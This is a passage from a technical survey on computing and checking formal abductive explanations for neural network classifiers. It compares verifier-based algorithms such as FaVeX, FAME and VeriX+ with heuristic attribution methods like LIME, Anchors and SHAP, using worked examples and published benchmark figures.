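The search for a smallest abductive explanation is more vulnerable to "unknown" answers, because they neither confirm a candidate nor rule it out. The search can skip the candidate and look for a larger sufficient set, but the set it finds is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest.

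### Minimal relative to a verifier

A weaker goal is a set from which this particular verifier cannot free another feature. One pass of the deletion algorithm finds such a set if a verifier that fails on one region also fails on every region containing it. Interval bounds have this property because narrower input ranges never produce wider output ranges. The set {1, 2, 3} is therefore minimal relative to interval bounds, although it is not an abductive explanation.

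*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) points out that CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, lacks the property. The slope α of the lower line can cause this. A common rule sets α to 1 if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 if it extends further below.

Consider the example network at (0.6, 0.4, 1), where the score is −0.2 and the class is "no". Let the radius be 0.9. To prove a "no", the verifier needs an upper bound on the score that is not positive. With x1 fixed, the linear bound is

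g ≤ 1.2 + (x2 + x3) − α·(x2 + x3 − 1) − 2.4

If only x3 is free, it ranges from 0.1 to 1, and the third unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.4. The rule sets α to 0, the bound is 0.2, and the proof fails. If x2 is free as well, the third unit's input ranges from −0.9 to 1. The rule now sets α to 1, x2 and x3 cancel, and the bound is −0.2, so the proof succeeds even though the region is larger.

If the deletion algorithm tests the features in the order 3, 2, 1, it keeps 3, frees 2, keeps 1 and returns {1, 3}. If it then tested feature 3 again, it could free that feature and return {1}. A second pass is therefore sometimes worthwhile when the verifier is incomplete.

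A better slope would also have solved the problem here, because α = 1 gives −0.2 in both cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes how to refine the slope for each query by gradient ascent. But time limits cause similar irregularities, since a verifier may finish a query on a large region and time out on a smaller one. The result can then depend on the speed of the computer.

### Freeing the undecided features too

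On large networks, nearly every query that fails to prove sufficiency may end undecided. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations within a radius for a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. On average over three images, the algorithm kept 452 of the 784 pixels and found no counterexample for any of them. The proof shows that the other 332 pixels can vary together, but not whether the decision depends on all 452 remaining pixels or only a few.

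De Palma and colleagues therefore define a verifier-optimal explanation, which divides the features into three groups:

- Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the class.
- Unknowns are features whose queries ended undecided.
- Counterfactuals are features whose queries produced a counterexample.

The explanation consists of the unknowns and the counterfactuals, which form a sufficient set because their values together guarantee the decision. With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, so the result is an ordinary abductive explanation.

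The important change is in the queries. The usual algorithm fixes an undecided feature again before it tests the next one. The new algorithm lets it keep varying, so each query covers a larger region, where a counterexample is more likely to exist and easier to find. The example network shows the difference, using interval bounds together with a search for counterexamples, in the order 2, 3, 1:

| Feature tested | Usual algorithm | New algorithm |
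|---|---|---|
| 2 | frees 2: undecided | frees 2: undecided |
| 3 | frees 3: undecided | frees 2 and 3: counterexample (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | frees 1: counterexample (0, 1, 1) | frees 1 and 2: counterexample (0, 1, 1) |

Both algorithms return {1, 2, 3}, but the new one labels features 1 and 3 as counterfactuals and only feature 2 as unknown. The counterfactuals are the features that deletion would keep if all the unknowns could be freed. If a stronger verifier later proves that the invariants and the unknowns can vary together, the counterfactuals alone form an abductive explanation, as {1, 3} does here. Without such a proof, only the union of the counterfactuals and the unknowns has a guarantee.

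The name "counterfactual" is misleading, because these features are not contrastive explanations. Changing feature 3 alone cannot flip the decision, and the counterexample for it also changes feature 2. The set {1, 3} is not a contrastive explanation either, since changing feature 1 alone flips the decision. The label also doesn't show that a feature is needed in the reported set, because {1, 2} is sufficient without feature 3. The usual algorithm finds fewer counterexamples than the new one, but each of them proves that the feature is needed in the reported set.

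Letting the unknowns vary can also make the explanation larger than it needs to be with the same verifier. De Palma and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small breast cancer classifier that has nine features. Their verifier proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together. But the new algorithm tests feature 8 while the undecided feature 7 is also free, finds a counterexample, and keeps feature 8. The resulting explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, although the same verifier could have freed feature 8. The definition requires that the verifier cannot add any kept feature to the invariants, so this example contradicts the paper's theorem that the algorithm always meets the definition.

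If a query succeeds while the unknowns are free, the proof covers them as well as the feature being tested. The published algorithm makes only the tested feature an invariant, although it could do the same for all the unknowns.

### Faster queries with FaVeX

FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma and colleagues, can compute explanations under either definition and saves time by reusing information from earlier queries.

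Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins with a binary search that tries to free many features at once. It gives each batch query only a tenth of the usual time limit. Once a query about a single feature fails, FaVeX tests all the remaining features one at a time. A good traversal order starts with the features that can be freed, so long runs of them are rare after the first failure and further batch queries would mostly waste time.

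Consecutive queries usually differ by one feature, so the ReLU splits that helped with one query may help with the next. FaVeX stores the cases in which the last search ended and starts the next search from them. It recomputes each case's bounds because the region has changed and the old bounds may no longer hold. It discards the stored cases if there are too many.

FaVeX also speeds up the search for counterexamples. It takes the input at which the previous search came closest to another class and varies only the newly freed feature. Bassan and Katz used a verifier for a similar shortcut, whereas FaVeX follows the gradient from 128 starting points in parallel. This restricted attack can miss a counterexample. In the example network, varying x2 leaves the score at 0.6, so the previous search may end at (1, 1, 1), where changing x3 alone doesn't change the class. A miss only adds time, because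 the verifier then searches the whole region.

The table gives the average time in seconds to compute an explanation under the usual definition, over 100 images per row. The fully connected networks have 20 or 100 ReLUs, and every method uses the same verifier and traversal order.

| Task | ReLUs | Radius | Pixels kept | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
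| Traffic signs | 20 | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| Digits | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| Photographs | 100 | 0.008 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

The restricted attack made the largest improvement. For the larger sign network, reusing cases cut the binary search from 477 to 275 seconds. Adding the attack cut it to 55 seconds, and switching to single features cut it to 30.

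De Palma and colleagues also changed the traversal order. VeriX+ ranks features by a lower bound on the predicted class's score, whereas FaVeX ranks them by a lower bound on the gap between that score and the nearest rival's. Ordering by tighter bounds did not always shorten the explanations. On the smaller digit network, they averaged 71 pixels with interval bounds and 80 with the tighter linear bounds. On the larger digit network, the VeriX+ order gave the shortest explanations, at 77 pixels.

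For the larger convolutional networks, the comparison is between the two definitions. FaVeX computed all the explanations in this table:

| Network and task | Images | Definition | Pixels kept | With a counterexample | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 ReLUs, digits | 10 | usual | 248 | 0 | 2,690 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 613 |
| 24,600 ReLUs, photographs | 10 | usual | 461 | 0 | 8,984 |
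| | | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 1,151 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | 3 | usual | 452 | 0 | 14,318 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 4,447 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, photographs | 3 | usual | 731 | 0 | 25,487 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 6,533 |

The new definition makes the explanations less than 3 per cent larger, and the runs take a quarter to a third of the time, or less. A query ends early if the verifier finds a counterexample, but an undecided query can use up its whole time limit.

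Most of the counterexamples come from the new definition rather than the faster algorithm. On the largest digit network, testing one pixel at a time under that definition already found counterexamples for 142 pixels, in 7,980 seconds. Binary search alone was slower, at 9,165 seconds, because so many pixels had to stay in the explanation that most batches failed. Reusing cases made almost no difference on this network. On photographs, FaVeX was only about 5 per cent faster than testing one pixel at a time.

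Whether a pixel counts as a counterfactual or an unknown also depends on the settings. For the largest photograph network, two traversal orders gave explanations of nearly the same size (733 and 729 pixels) but with different numbers of counterfactuals (467 and 513). For the largest digit network, changing the limit on stored cases reduced the number of counterfactuals from 207 to 186. The labels are therefore a poor way to compare the importance of individual pixels.

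The results for the largest networks come from three images per task. De Palma and colleagues also chose networks trained to be provably robust, which are much easier to verify than ordinary networks. They argue that the counterfactual pixels reveal an interpretable change from one digit to another, but their evidence is example images rather than a user study.

### Carrying over what a search has ruled out

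Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conclusions from earlier queries, not just the list of cases. Their method, built into Marabou, records conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the verifier has shown cannot occur in any counterexample in the region. A conflict also holds in every smaller region inside the original, so the verifier can skip that combination there.

Suppose the algorithm tries to free features 2 and 3 of the example network together. The verifier first checks the case where the third unit is active. The score is always 0.6 there, so the verifier records this case as a conflict. It then finds the counterexample (1, 0, 0) in the inactive case. When the algorithm next tries to free feature 2 alone, x3 is fixed at 1, so the third unit is always active. The recorded conflict therefore proves that feature 2 can be freed, and the verifier doesn't need to recalculate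 the score.

Conflicts carry over only when the next region is smaller, such as when a batch fails and the algorithm tries half of it. After a success, the next query frees more features, so the old conflicts may no longer hold. FaVeX can reuse its cases in both situations because it recomputes the bounds.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional traffic-sign network, with guarantees over the whole input domain. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those 70, reuse reduced the average explanation size reached within the time limit from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, and explanations shrank somewhat faster after about the first 20 seconds. The method helped more with other verification tasks, where it was up to 1.9 times as fast, so the gain here was probably small because conflicts rarely carry over between explanation queries.

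### Intervals first, then an exact solver

An undecided answer from a quick check does not compromise minimality if an exact solver can settle the question afterwards. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) combines interval bounds with a MILP solver in this way. For each feature, the method first propagates intervals. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, the method frees the feature without calling the solver.

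Even when the intervals prove nothing, they make the solver's problem easier. Before explaining anything, the method computes the exact range of every unit over the whole domain. During the search, the new intervals are often narrower than these ranges because many features are fixed. For each unit's lower and upper limits, the method uses the tighter of the two values in the big-M constraints. If a unit is always active or always inactive within those limits, the method removes its 0/1 variable.

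In the example network, with x1 and x3 fixed at 1, freeing x2 gives an interval bound of −0.4, which is inconclusive. But the same calculation shows that the third unit's input lies between 0 and 1, so the unit is always active. The solver can therefore skip the inactive case and find the true minimum of 0.6 with a linear program. The deletion algorithm then returns {1, 3} instead of {1, 2, 3}.

Gomes and colleagues compared their method with the original 2018 method, which produces the same explanations. All guarantees cover the whole input domain. The times are totals for all the explanations in a row:

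| Task and network | Explanations | Original method, seconds | With intervals, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar signals, 6 layers of 8 units | 21 | 17 | 32 |
| 64-pixel digits, 3 layers of 8 units | 180 | 187 | 189 |
| 64-pixel digits, 6 layers of 12 units | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| 784-pixel digits, 4 layers of 8 units | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| 784-pixel digits, 6 layers of 8 units | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

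The method was up to nine times as fast on the harder problems but slower on several of the easier ones. Gomes and colleagues describe the overhead of the additional steps as minimal, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. For the last network, the reported solver time fell from 9,152 to 0.13 seconds, so almost all of the remaining 2,513 seconds was spent outside the solver. Work outside the solver took only about 19 seconds with the original method. A more efficient implementation of the interval step might therefore save much more time.

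Intervals can show that a feature is unnecessary but never that it is needed, so every pixel in the 20 explanations required a solver call. A solver time of 0.13 seconds is surprisingly low for that many calls, so the total times are the safer comparison.

The method preserves minimality only if the solver finishes. None of the networks in these tests had more than 100 units. Gomes and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds, such as linear ones, could extend the method to larger networks.

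## Can many features be checked at once, or the network simplified first?

Testing every feature separately and then freeing all those that pass would be fast but unsound. In the example network at (1, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 would each pass on their own, but freeing both no longer guarantees the prediction.

Features that must stay in the explanation can be checked separately, because a counterexample for one remains valid when more features are freed. Freeing several features together does require a joint proof, which FAME, the method by Boumazouza and colleagues, obtains for many features at a time.

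### Giving each feature a cost

A verifier's yes-or-no answer does not reveal how close a feature comes to flipping the decision. Linear bounds do. When all three features can vary over the whole domain, linear bound propagation gives the example network the bound

g ≥ 2·x1 + (x2 + x3)/2 − 2.4

At (1, 1, 1), the right-hand side is 0.6, which is the margin available. Freeing a feature can use up part of this margin by lowering the bound. The largest possible drop is the feature's weight times the distance it can move in the harmful direction, which is 2 for feature 1 and 0.5 each for features 2 and 3.

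The bound is a sum with one term per feature, so the costs of several freed features add up. A set of features can therefore vary together if

total cost of the freed features < margin

Freeing feature 2 uses 0.5 of the 0.6, and the remaining 0.1 is too little for feature 3. The method therefore frees only one of the two, and it never frees feature 1. A single bound calculation is enough to decide all these cases. Any set that fits is safe to free, but a set that doesn't fit may also be safe, because the bounds can be too loose.

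With two classes, the method can easily find the largest set of features to free by starting with those that reduce the margin least and stopping before the total reduction exceeds the margin. With more classes, each competing class has its own margin, and freeing a feature can reduce each margin by a different amount. Finding the largest set that stays within all the margins is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding several limits, and it is NP-hard.

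A MILP solver can find the largest batch, but FAME normally uses a greedy rule. For each feature, the rule calculates what share of each rival's margin freeing it could use up, and takes the highest share. It then frees the feature whose highest share is lowest. This can miss the largest batch. Suppose there are two rivals, each with a margin of 10, and freeing each of three features could use up (6, 6), (7, 0) and (0, 7) of those margins. The rule frees the first feature, which leaves too little margin to free either of the others, even though the second and third could have been freed together.

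In practice the loss was small. On four image networks, one round of the greedy rule kept at most about 9 more pixels than the MILP solver and ran 9 to 13 times as fast.

### Limiting how many features vary

The first bounds have to hold when every feature varies, so they are often too loose to free any feature. In the example network at (1, 0.5, 0.5), the score is again 0.6. The bound above is only 0.1 there, and freeing either feature 2 or feature 3 requires 0.25, so the bound allows neither. But feature 2 can vary alone, because the score then never falls below 0.1.

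FAME tightens the bounds by assuming that at most m features differ from the given input, without specifying which. With m = 1, the third unit's input ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from −1 to 1, and the bound becomes

g ≥ 2·x1 + (x2 + x3)/2 − 2.15

The margin is now 0.35, the cost of feature 2 is still 0.25, and the method can free it.

The same limit, m, must apply to the number of features freed. At (1, 1, 1) with m = 1, the third unit is always active and the bound is 2·x1 − 1.4, so freeing features 2 and 3 does not change it. The margin alone would allow both to be freed, but the bound holds only while at most one feature varies, so only one of them may be. The published pseudocode compares the size of the batch with m before adding a feature rather than after. Taken literally, it would free both features and return {1}. One more verifier query on the finished set would catch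 such an error.

After freeing each batch, FAME recalculates the bounds for a region where the freed features and at most m others can vary. This region is smaller than one where any features can vary up to the same total number, so the new bounds can be tighter and FAME may be able to free more features. It must still count the effects of features freed earlier, because those features still vary. In each round, FAME tries every value of m and keeps the largest batch. When it can't free any features as a batch, it uses linear bounds to test the remaining ones individually.

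The result is sufficient, and these bounds cannot free another single feature. To get a true abductive explanation, FAME adds an exact phase. It first runs quick gradient-based searches for counterexamples, which identify features that must stay in the explanation. VeriX+ then tests the rest with an exact verifier. In the example at (1, 1, 1), once feature 2 is free, the searches can find the counterexamples (0, 1, 1) for feature 1 and (1, 0, 0) for feature 3, so no exact query is needed to prove that {1, 3} is minimal.

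FAME does not need a traversal order in advance, and Boumazouza and colleagues describe it as free of one, but the costs still determine which features it frees first, and the later phases test features in a chosen order. In the example, only an arbitrary tie-break determines whether the user sees {1, 2} or {1, 3}.

### FAME and VeriX+ compared

The baseline was VeriX+, the method Wu, Li and colleagues describe in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*. The tests used four of the VeriX+ networks, which have only 20 ReLUs each. The radius was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Each cell gives the average number of pixels kept and the time in seconds. FAME uses the greedy rule throughout.

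| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 | 448, 0.4 | 225, 8.8 | 224, 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 | 190, 0.5 | 122, 5.6 | 114, 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 | 243, 1.0 | 333, 5.3 | 333, 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 | 379, 1.4 | 322, 7.4 | 322, 138.1 |

On the convolutional sign network, repeated FAME took 7 seconds to find sets of 322 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find sets of 338. FAME's sets are not proven minimal, but they can still be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal sets because the two methods free different pixels early on and end with different sets.

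The paper states that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but on the fully connected sign network its explanations have 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+. The exact phase doesn't help because it can only remove pixels from the set it receives and cannot reverse an earlier choice of which pixels to free.

For that network, the average set grows from 243 pixels after one round to 333 when the step is repeated, even though repeating it should only free more pixels. The paper does not explain the increase, but the averages may cover different images. The 333 figure is safer because the exact phase started from those sets.

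The digit results depend on a weak baseline. In the original VeriX+ experiments, which used the same networks and radius, explanations averaged about 180 pixels for the fully connected network and 101 for the convolutional one, compared with 280 and 160 in the baseline. FAME's digit explanations are larger than the original VeriX+ ones. The two papers may have used different images or time limits, so we won't know which method gives smaller explanations until someone runs both under the same conditions.

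The time savings are clearer, at least when users don't need a proof of minimality. With the exact phase included, explanations for the fully connected digit network took as long as with VeriX+ alone. For the convolutional sign network, the counterexample searches left about 220 of the 322 pixels undecided. The exact phase then ran on them for about 130 seconds without shrinking the average set.

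Boumazouza and colleagues call the number of undecided pixels the distance to minimality, though it is only an upper limit on how many pixels could still be removed. For the fully connected digit network, it averaged 44, but the exact phase removed less than one pixel per image.

### A residual network

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a residual network with five convolutional layers that classifies photographs. Some of its connections skip layers and add an earlier output to a later one. The images have 1,024 pixels, and the radius was 2/255, or two steps of brightness out of 255. VeriX+ with its exact verifier consistently ran out of time or memory.

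One round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average over 100 images, because linear bounds become loose in a deep network. Repeating the rounds and tightening the bounds between them raised the average to 476 pixels, or 46 per cent of the image, in about 32 minutes.

The average for the complete procedure is lower, at 241 freed pixels, although its extra step should only free more. According to the paper, this average covers the full dataset, so the two averages may describe different sets of images. An explanation contains 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels on average, depending on which figure applies. The network was also trained to resist changes within this radius, which usually makes proofs easier.

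The paper presents these as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. De Palma and colleagues have explained convolutional networks with far more ReLUs, but those networks had been trained to be easy to verify.

### Merging units into a smaller network

FAME leaves the network unchanged and reduces the number of queries. Bassan and colleagues instead reduce the computation each query needs by running it on a smaller network. Their method removes some hidden units from a layer and replaces each one's output with an interval containing every value the unit can take in the region being tested. It multiplies these intervals by the units' outgoing weights and adds the results to the next layer's biases. The smaller network then returns a range of scores for each class instead of a single score.

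Units whose output hardly changes are the best to remove. Sigmoid units are a typical case, because they map any number into the range from 0 to 1 and their output is always close to 1 for large inputs. Replacing such a unit with a narrow interval loses very little.

In the example network, suppose we test {1, 2}, so x1 and x2 stay at 1 and x3 varies. The first unit always returns 1, and its interval is the single value 1. Removing it leaves two units and the score

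g = 2 + ReLU(x2 + x3) − ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 2.4

An exact verifier finds the minimum of 0.6 and proves that {1, 2} suffices. If we remove the second and third units instead, the score ranges from −0.4 to 1.6, the same as with interval bounds, and the proof fails.

A sufficient set for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original one. For every allowed input, each removed unit's real output lies within its interval, so the inputs to the next layer lie within the ranges the smaller network computes, and the same holds for each later layer up to the class scores. If the predicted class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest, its real score must also exceed theirs. The intervals are only guaranteed to hold for the input region used to calculate them, so the method must build a new reduced network whenever it frees another feature.

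### When to restore the units

When a proof fails on the reduced network, either the features really are insufficient or the intervals are too wide. The method therefore runs the reduced network's counterexample through the original network.

If the class also changes in the original network, the tested feature has to stay, and no larger network is needed. This happens in the example when we free feature 1 and keep the others fixed. With the first unit replaced by the interval from 0 to 1, the score ranges from −1.4 to 0.6. The original network also classifies the candidate (0, 1, 1) as "no", so feature 1 stays.

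If the original network keeps its class, the counterexample is spurious. For example, with the second and third units removed, the search might propose (1, 1, 0), but the original network gives this input a score of 0.6. The method then restores some of the removed units and repeats the query, a step called refinement. The new ranges always lie inside the old ones if refinement only restores units.

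Bassan and colleagues start with 10 per cent of the units and add another 10 per cent at each refinement, up to the full network. For each new feature, they start at the size that last produced a proof, because queries get harder as more features vary. Refinement can increase the number of queries, so the method saves time only if enough queries succeed on small networks.

If the verifier can answer every query on the full network, the final explanation is the same one the deletion algorithm would find by checking features in the same order. CORA, the verifier used in the tests, computes bounds on the network's outputs rather than their exact values, so the resulting explanations are sufficient but may not be minimal.

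The tests used a digit network with seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units and convolutional networks for photographs and traffic signs. The radius was 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for photographs. The table compares the method with the deletion algorithm on the full network. The last two columns come from runs with a time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for photographs and 10,000 for signs.

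| Task | Seconds, full network | Seconds, merged units | Pixels kept at the limit, full network | Pixels kept at the limit, merged units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

Merging reduced the average time by 41 per cent for digits, 36 per cent for photographs and 56 per cent for signs. The reduction was largest for signs because their query time depends most on network size. A query for signs took 1.9 seconds with 10 per cent of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent. For photographs, the times were 0.35 and 0.93 seconds, and most of that increase came before the network reached half its size.

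Refinement, which lets the simplified network grow, gave smaller explanations than any fixed size tested. For digits, with the same time limit, the explanation contained 204 pixels with refinement and 286 with the best fixed size, 50 per cent of the units. Keeping 10 per cent of the units left 507 pixels because many proofs failed, and keeping 90 per cent left 373 because each query took longer.

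Traversal order still affects explanation size. In a separate test on digits, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the method tested the least sensitive pixels first and 231 when it tested them in the image's normal order.

The type of unit may also affect the gain. With ReLUs instead of sigmoids in the digit network, merging reduced the explanation only from 440 to 380 pixels. That run had a time limit of 20 seconds instead of 100, which may account for some of the difference. On a medical text benchmark with few non-linear units, the average time barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, and the average explanation size stayed the same.

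Bassan and colleagues also report 36 seconds per explanation for the aircraft taxiing task, compared with the 8,815 seconds published for VeriX on its largest network. The two methods use different verifiers, and the comparison does not include a run of the same verifier without merging, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the smaller network.

Users can stop the method at any stage and still have a sufficient set. Bassan and colleagues suggest that the intermediate sets also offer insight into the network. For one traffic sign, the method freed the pixels of the sign's red circle using only the coarsest network, so they infer that the circle is not very important. But the stage at which a pixel becomes free also depends on how many other pixels were free when the method tested it.

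### Letting later queries learn from earlier ones

Even with larger batches and smaller networks, the search sends the verifier a series of similar queries. Elsaleh and colleagues record conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that contain no counterexample, so that the verifier can avoid repeating some work in later queries.

A SAT solver running alongside Marabou stores each conflict, a combination of unit states that an earlier query ruled out, as a clause. If the verifier's current case contains the whole combination, the SAT solver rejects it at once. If the case contains all but one of the states, the solver infers that the remaining unit must be in the opposite state. For example, if an earlier query ruled out "unit A active and unit B inactive", a later search that assumes A is active can also treat B as active and needs no split for B.

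Elsaleh and colleagues measured the benefit on three tasks: finding the largest radius within which a digit keeps its class, verifying a spacecraft docking controller by repeatedly splitting the input region, and computing explanations for traffic signs. The table gives averages per task, and "uses" counts both rejected cases and inferred states.

| Task | Conflicts recorded | Uses | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
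| Largest safe radius | 107.4 | 8.2 | 1.35 times |
| Splitting the input region | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.92 times |
| Explanations | 92.1 | 2.3 | none reported |

The speed-up of up to 1.9 times in the paper's abstract therefore comes from the docking controller. For explanations, the paper reports only the slightly smaller sets described earlier, and the averages in the table cover only the images with reusable conflicts.

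Shorter conflicts might be useful more often. The method records every ReLU state the verifier had assumed when a case failed, including states that played no part in the failure. If the states of units A and B alone rule out a counterexample but the record also includes the state of a third unit, C, the conflict doesn't apply when C is in its other state. Elsaleh and colleagues leave removing such unnecessary states to future work because finding them takes extra computation.

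## Do heuristic attribution methods pass a formal check, and how do size and cost compare?

Attribution methods skip the computation that proofs require. Most score every feature, and users tend to treat the highest-scoring features as the reason for the decision. A verifier can test whether those features are sufficient, as it can for any other set.

### What gradients, LIME and Anchors compute

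Gradient saliency rates a feature by how fast the predicted class's score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. One backward pass through the network rates all features, but the ratings describe only very small changes. At (1, 1, 1), the second and third units of the example network cancel, so the gradient is (2, 0, 0) and only feature 1 gets a nonzero rating. Fixing feature 1 alone does not guarantee the "yes", however, because the network's score is −0.4 at (1, 0, 0).

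*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, describes a large class of methods that vary the input and build something interpretable from the results. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, works this way. It runs the model on random variations of the input and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the outputs. Variations closer to the input count for more in the fit. The simple model is meant to behave like the original near the input, and its weights serve as the scores.

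LIME's weights depend on how it varies the input. Suppose it randomly sets features of (1, 1, 1) to 0 and fits a weighted sum to the example network's score. If each feature has a 50% chance of being set to 0, the weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If the chance is 10%, they are 2, 0.1 and 0.1, which is close to the gradient. Neither set of weights shows how many features are sufficient. The top feature alone is not sufficient, but the top two are, whichever of the two tied features LIME ranks second.

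Anchors, the successor to LIME that La Malfa and colleagues tested on text, returns a rule instead of scores. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on making the method faster, defines the output as a rule that matches the given input, reaches a chosen precision with a chosen confidence, and covers as many inputs as possible. A rule's precision is the share of matching inputs that receive the same class as the given input, which is the probability used earlier to define probabilistic sufficiency. In the example network, with uniformly distributed features and a threshold of 0.9, Anchors could therefore return a rule that uses only feature 1. It estimates precision by running the model on samples, concentrating them on the most promising rules.

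### Testing, repairing and reducing a selected set

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, use a solver to check the features that a heuristic selects. A single query tests whether the set is sufficient. If it is, the deletion algorithm tries to free the features one by one to find any that are redundant.

If the solver finds a counterexample, the method repairs the set by running the deletion algorithm on all the features. It tests those outside the heuristic's set first, so that the original choices are more likely to be kept. For the set {1} in the example network, the solver returns (1, 0, 0). The repair then frees feature 2 and keeps features 3 and 1, which gives {1, 3}. The repair does not always change the set as little as possible, and Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that an efficient method could guarantee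 that.

They illustrate the procedure with a small tree ensemble that classifies animals. Each of its seven trees scores one class by testing one feature: tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk or venom. For a pit viper, the ensemble answers "reptile", and Anchors returns this rule:

no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins

A toad matches the rule, but the ensemble classifies it as an amphibian. Birds match it too, and the ensemble recognises them by their feathers. The rule also contains padding, because no tree tests for hair or teeth. The repaired explanation keeps only the two useful conditions and adds four others:

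no milk, no fins, no feathers, a backbone, no legs, a tail

Every animal that matches this longer rule gets the answer "reptile", whether it is venomous or not.

### Results on boosted trees

The largest of these tests used boosted trees, not neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model with 50 trees per class on each of five tabular datasets and checked the LIME and Anchors explanations of every distinct record. An explanation counted as sufficient only if it guaranteed the prediction over the whole input domain. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) added results for SHAP. Each cell gives the percentages of explanations that were insufficient, sufficient but redundant, and minimal.

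| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3, 7.9, 30.8 | 80.5, 1.6, 17.9 | 70.7, 10.2, 19.1 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 24.0, 0.4, 75.6 | 3.0, 0.0, 97.0 | 17.0, 2.5, 80.5 |
| Recidivism | 94.1, 4.6, 1.3 | 99.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 85.9, 7.9, 6.2 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 71.9, 20.6, 7.5 | 84.4, 1.7, 13.9 | 60.4, 27.8, 11.8 |
| German (credit) | 85.3, 14.6, 0.1 | 99.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 63.0, 37.0, 0.0 |

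On four of the five datasets, most explanations from all three methods failed the formal check. The lending data are the exception, probably because the decisions are simple. A minimal explanation of a lending decision contains only 1.4 features on average, so a heuristic has a good chance of finding it. On the German credit data, a smallest explanation has at least three features and averages 6.3, so a rule with one or two features cannot pass. Anchors returns 2.2 features on average for these data.

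LIME requires the user to set how many features it selects. Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of a minimal explanation that their own tool had already found, a number an ordinary user would not have. Even with this advantage, LIME failed the test on most records in four datasets.

However, a set counts as insufficient if there is even one counterexample anywhere in the domain, including one that describes a person who could not exist. The claim for Anchors is only that exceptions are rare, so a failure here does not contradict it.

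### Counting the exceptions

A fairer test of Anchors is whether exceptions to its rules are as rare as its precision estimate implies. The animal example is small enough to count by hand. The trees test five features that the Anchors rule for the pit viper leaves free, so there are 32 combinations of yes and no. The ensemble predicts "reptile" for only three of them. If all combinations count equally, the rule's precision is about 9 per cent.

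Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, made the same calculation for binarized neural networks. They translated each network into clauses, added the rule as further clauses, and used the program ApproxMC3 to estimate how many inputs satisfy them all. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that have the original class. The networks had three internal blocks and an output block, with about 25 units per layer. The formula for the income data had 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses.

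The study covered decisions for which Anchors estimated a precision of about 0.99. Ignatiev reports these averages over 300 samples:

| Dataset | Anchors' estimate | Counted over all inputs | Counted near the given input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

According to Anchors, about 1 matching input in 100 should be an exception. The count was 8 to 20 in 100 even near the given input, and up to 33 in 100 over the whole domain.

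These counts are estimates. With the settings used, ApproxMC3 guarantees only that each count has at least an 80 per cent probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. A ratio of two such counts can be off by a factor of more than 3, so the guarantee alone does not rule out a true precision of 0.99. The case against Anchors therefore depends on the counter's accuracy in practice. Observed errors were about 4 per cent in earlier studies, and Narodytska and colleagues saw similar accuracy for ratios in their preliminary tests.

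The two figures also weight inputs differently. The counter treats every allowed combination of feature values as equally likely, whereas Anchors usually fills the free features with values from the training data. A rule can therefore hold for 99 per cent of realistic applicants but for a much smaller share of all possible combinations. The results show that Anchors' estimate does not apply to other inputs, but they do not show that Anchors miscalculated it.

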